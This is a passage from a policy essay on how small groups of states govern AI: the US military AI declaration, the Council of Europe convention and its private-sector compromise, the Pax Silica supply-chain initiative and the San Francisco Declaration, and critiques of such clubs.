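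The Political Declaration on military AI is hardly a club by the definition above, because any state may endorse it, but the United States alone wrote the text and chose whom to consult. It introduced the declaration in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Endorsing states should, among other things, review new weapons for legality, test them rigorously and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Military staff should be able to audit how developers built a system. The declaration is more specific on this point than the Geneva report of September 2026, which lost its traceability requirement.

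The revised text of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy dropped the first version's statement that humans should keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. As at the AI summits, support grew while the text became milder. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

### How the Council of Europe kept the United States in

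The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* is legally the strongest of these texts. Governments adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Parties must, for example, assess the risks of AI systems to human rights and give people a way to complain about decisions that seriously affect them.

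The negotiators came from the 46 members, the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Early drafts covered AI systems run by either public authorities or companies. Including companies would have mattered a lot, since they develop nearly all advanced systems and run many of those that decide who gets a loan, a job interview or an insurance policy.

According to press reports from the time, the United States wanted the convention to cover only public authorities unless a party chose to include companies. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom reportedly supported this. The European Commission wanted companies covered. Campaigners published open letters against exempting companies, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned before the last round of talks in March 2024 that the text was becoming too weak.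 Campaigners had less influence on the wording than they wanted because governments had moved the drafting into states-only meetings in early 2023, reportedly at American request.

The compromise is in Article 3, which requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. It may change its declaration at any time.

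This is weaker than the early drafts but stronger than an exemption, because a party cannot ignore companies. How much stronger depends on what counts as appropriate. A government could argue that voluntary promises by AI companies are enough, and the text makes that argument hard to refute. The convention also does not cover national defence, lets parties exclude activities that protect national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use.

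The United States had no formal veto over any of this, because it is an observer at the Council of Europe without a vote, and the member states can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. The other governments gave way because they wanted the country with most of the leading AI companies to join. A club can therefore formally meet the fourth condition and still write a text to suit its least willing important participant, as summit hosts can.

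The concession got the United States to sign the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened. The administration that signed left office four and a half months later, and its successor says it rejects global governance of AI, so ratification looks unlikely. The weaker clause remains in the treaty for everyone, as the concessions do in the nuclear test ban.

The damage is probably smaller than campaigners feared. The EU can apply its own AI Act to companies whatever the convention allows, and other parties can choose the stricter option. Gilligan's argument about treaties that let reluctant states do less applies here, because the United Kingdom or Japan may take a lighter approach without weakening European law. The clause does the most harm in countries without such a law, where the treaty might have forced the government to write one.

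The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It did not have them by the end of 2025.

### A club with something to offer

Pax Silica comes closest to Nordhaus's design because its members control goods that outsiders want. The US State Department launched the group in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres. The *Pax Silica Declaration* says members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technologies behind the AI economy.

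In return, members state their intention to cooperate on investment screening, protect sensitive technology and reduce "excessive dependencies". The declaration does not commit them to any particular measure or set out a procedure for making decisions. Its typical verbs are "encourage", "support" and "intend", and it qualifies mentions of joint action with "as appropriate". According to Euronews, cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), the European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force.

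The version of the Pax Silica declaration in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* has a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy, which is missing from the copy on a Lithuanian government website. Somebody may have removed the paragraph to make the declaration easier for later members to sign, though the two copies do not show who did so or why.

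Pax Silica grew fast. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told the Hudson Institute that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had just joined and India would follow. In June, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it reached 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. At that month's summit, covered in Combs's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

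A club can therefore also coordinate its members on lighter rules. If a government drops a planned safety law because it signed the June statement, the statement has changed policy, but in the opposite direction to what supporters of small clubs usually expect.

Only ten governments signed the more specific San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed on a common framework for identifying what to protect, including sensitive technologies (such as materials and manufacturing methods) and critical infrastructure (such as ports, energy networks and digital platforms). They also proposed five working groups, including one on the security and resilience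 of "super intelligence".

The fall from 35 signatories to ten fits the expected trade-off between breadth and depth. It may have a simpler cause, because the State Department presented the declaration at a "founders retreat" and may not have asked the other members to sign. Either way, the ten do not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, whose company ASML builds the machines that print them. Without these two, a deeper agreement has a large gap in the supply chain it is meant to protect.

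Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible results by mid-2026. He mentions a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise ports and customs, starting in Panama. He also describes a "hub-and-spoke" structure, in which the United States makes separate agreements with each partner. This avoids the veto, since one partner's refusal does not affect the others, but it leaves most of the bargaining power with Washington.

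Such a group could in principle use chips to support safety rules by selling the most advanced ones only to countries that require tests of powerful models, much as Nordhaus's club gives tariff-free trade only to countries with a carbon price. The declaration contains no such condition and does not mention dangers from AI models. Pax Silica is decent evidence that governments will join a club to gain access to technology, but not that they would accept burdensome limits on AI to stay in one.

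### The smallest possible club

In Nordhaus's simple model without penalties, countries of different sizes form pairs, with the largest joining the second largest. He thought the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States might be an example. The same two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not publish a joint result.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment, but China had not. A year later, the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for human control of AI in nuclear command systems. Comparing the two makes the bilateral talks look slightly more effective than they were, because Trump had replaced Biden by the time of the vote and the resolution went further than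 the Lima statement.

The pledge required neither country to change its forces, and neither can verify that the other is keeping it. It is valuable mainly because the two states whose agreement matters most accepted the same wording. A broader deal between them would meet the condition on capability better than any other club could, but either country could veto any part of it, and their aims differ more than those of G7 members.

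### Who loses from rules made in small groups

International lawyers objected to Naím's proposal immediately. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) argued that he and his critics had almost ignored legality and norms. A rule that twenty governments make does not legally bind the other 170, which may see little reason to respect it. *New Multilateralism* also points out that few scholars had asked whether the resulting patchwork of small agreements was good overall.

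Naím expected critics to call clubs undemocratic, and he answered that any country willing to accept the original group's rules should be able to join later. Countries that join later would still have no say in those rules, and developing countries would often be in that position. Kenya was the only African member among the ten founders of the safety institute network, and the G7 has no developing countries.

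A government's decision to join a club does not show that its citizens consent. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports large protests in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, or roughly 4,000 acres, although Bean gives 40,000. Supporters can reply that the protests concern one building project, which the Philippines can reject. That reply is weaker if rejecting the project also means losing access to chips.

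A club can set different rules for rich and poor members. Nordhaus would have exempted countries below a certain income from his club's obligations. Iverson (2024) modelled a two-tier version in which second-tier countries avoid tariffs by setting a carbon price that is a fixed fraction of the first tier's. In the model, the stable first tier consisted of just the United States and the EU. Global emission cuts were four and a half times as large as without coordination, but only a third of the efficient level. An AI club could similarly ask countries without frontier developers to report serious incidents and secure their data centres, and leave model testing to the countries that have them.

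China's main objection is that such clubs are directed against it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain. China has an obvious interest in saying so, and in July 2025 it proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation. But the American description is similar. The State Department presents Pax Silica as a coalition of trusted partners, which implies that some other states are not trusted.

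Rival groups are not always harmful. In the model described in VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, talks among the twenty or so largest emitters might break down into two or three competing treaties, but emissions would still fall, and each bloc's cuts would benefit the others. Rival groups might also benefit each other by testing their own AI models for dangerous capabilities, but not by trying to build more capable weapons. A club that cuts China off from chips also gives it less to lose by refusing to cooperate on safety.

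The last objection comes from inside the clubs. Tao, citing Euronews, reports that France described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", because the EU would depend even more on American technology. A Chinese academic makes the same argument in Tao's article, which appeared in a state newspaper and is hardly neutral. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also concludes that Europe's lack of a common semiconductor policy reduces its bargaining power, even though Europe has ASML.

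Dependence on one government also makes a club unstable. The United States wrote the Political Declaration, convened Pax Silica and supplied much of the capability that made the G7 code worth having. When US policy changed, the G7 changed its subject too. The alternative is a club without the United States, such as the governments that signed Macron's Paris Call. They agreed on more about severe risks than Pax Silica's members have, but they could not force the American companies that also signed to stay.
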